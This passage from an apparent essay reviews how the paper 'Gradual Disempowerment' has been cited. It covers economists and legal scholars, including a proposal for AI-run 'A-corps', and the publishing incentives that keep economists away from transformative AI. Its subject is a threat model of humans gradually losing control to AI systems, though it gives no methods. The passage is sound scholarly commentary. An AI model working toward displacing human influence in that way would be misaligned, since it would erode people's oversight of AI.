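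Writers in other fields have cited *Gradual Disempowerment*. Irwin and colleagues discuss it in one paragraph of their case for a token tax, next to their inaccurate description of oil states. Fazl Barez, one of the three authors, had spoken at the July 2025 workshop. Sahoo builds a simulation around the paper's thesis. His references include a classic review of organisational learning by Barbara Levitt and James March. They also include Korinek and Suh, Leggett, Millidge and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, all of which Kulveit and colleagues cite. Later papers can easily repeat an earlier paper's reading list and its gaps in this way.

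Legal scholars have treated gradual disempowerment as an objection they have to answer. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "A-corp", a company that people own but AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. They argue from principal-agent problems, the theory missing from *Gradual Disempowerment*. Because owners can't watch everything their AI does, they say, the law should give the AI something to lose. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, list restrictions on AI owning assets among their possible remedies.

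None of these papers measures whether people are losing influence. Measuring this would be the most useful contribution economists and political scientists could make, since they have the data and methods.

### Why economists might stay away

In a comment under Kulveit's 2026 essay, an economist called publishing on transformative AI "a nightmare". The commenter said that small changes to an established model are much easier to publish, but that the resulting work is probably irrelevant or misleading, as Kulveit had complained. The commenter's own research drops the usual division between capital and labour, one of the assumptions Kulveit wanted economists to question. Another reader was more hopeful, and thought economics had room for odd papers if somebody wrote the first one.

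One person's experience is weak evidence about a whole profession, and there are exceptions. Growiec and Prettner thank an editor and two anonymous reviewers, and MacInnes and colleagues published in a leading political science journal. But AI researchers and economists seem to face different incentives. The International Conference on Machine Learning has a track for position papers, which can argue a case without a new model or data set. This lets AI researchers publish a broad thesis quickly, with less risk that a specialist in oil states or the history of schooling will check the details. An economist has to satisfy specialists, who may reject an unfamiliar assumption before considering its implications.

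Kulveit wrote that he would love to see more than five to ten economists working seriously on these questions. If so few work on them now, AI researchers would have little to cite on an economy without human workers, even if they read everything those economists wrote.
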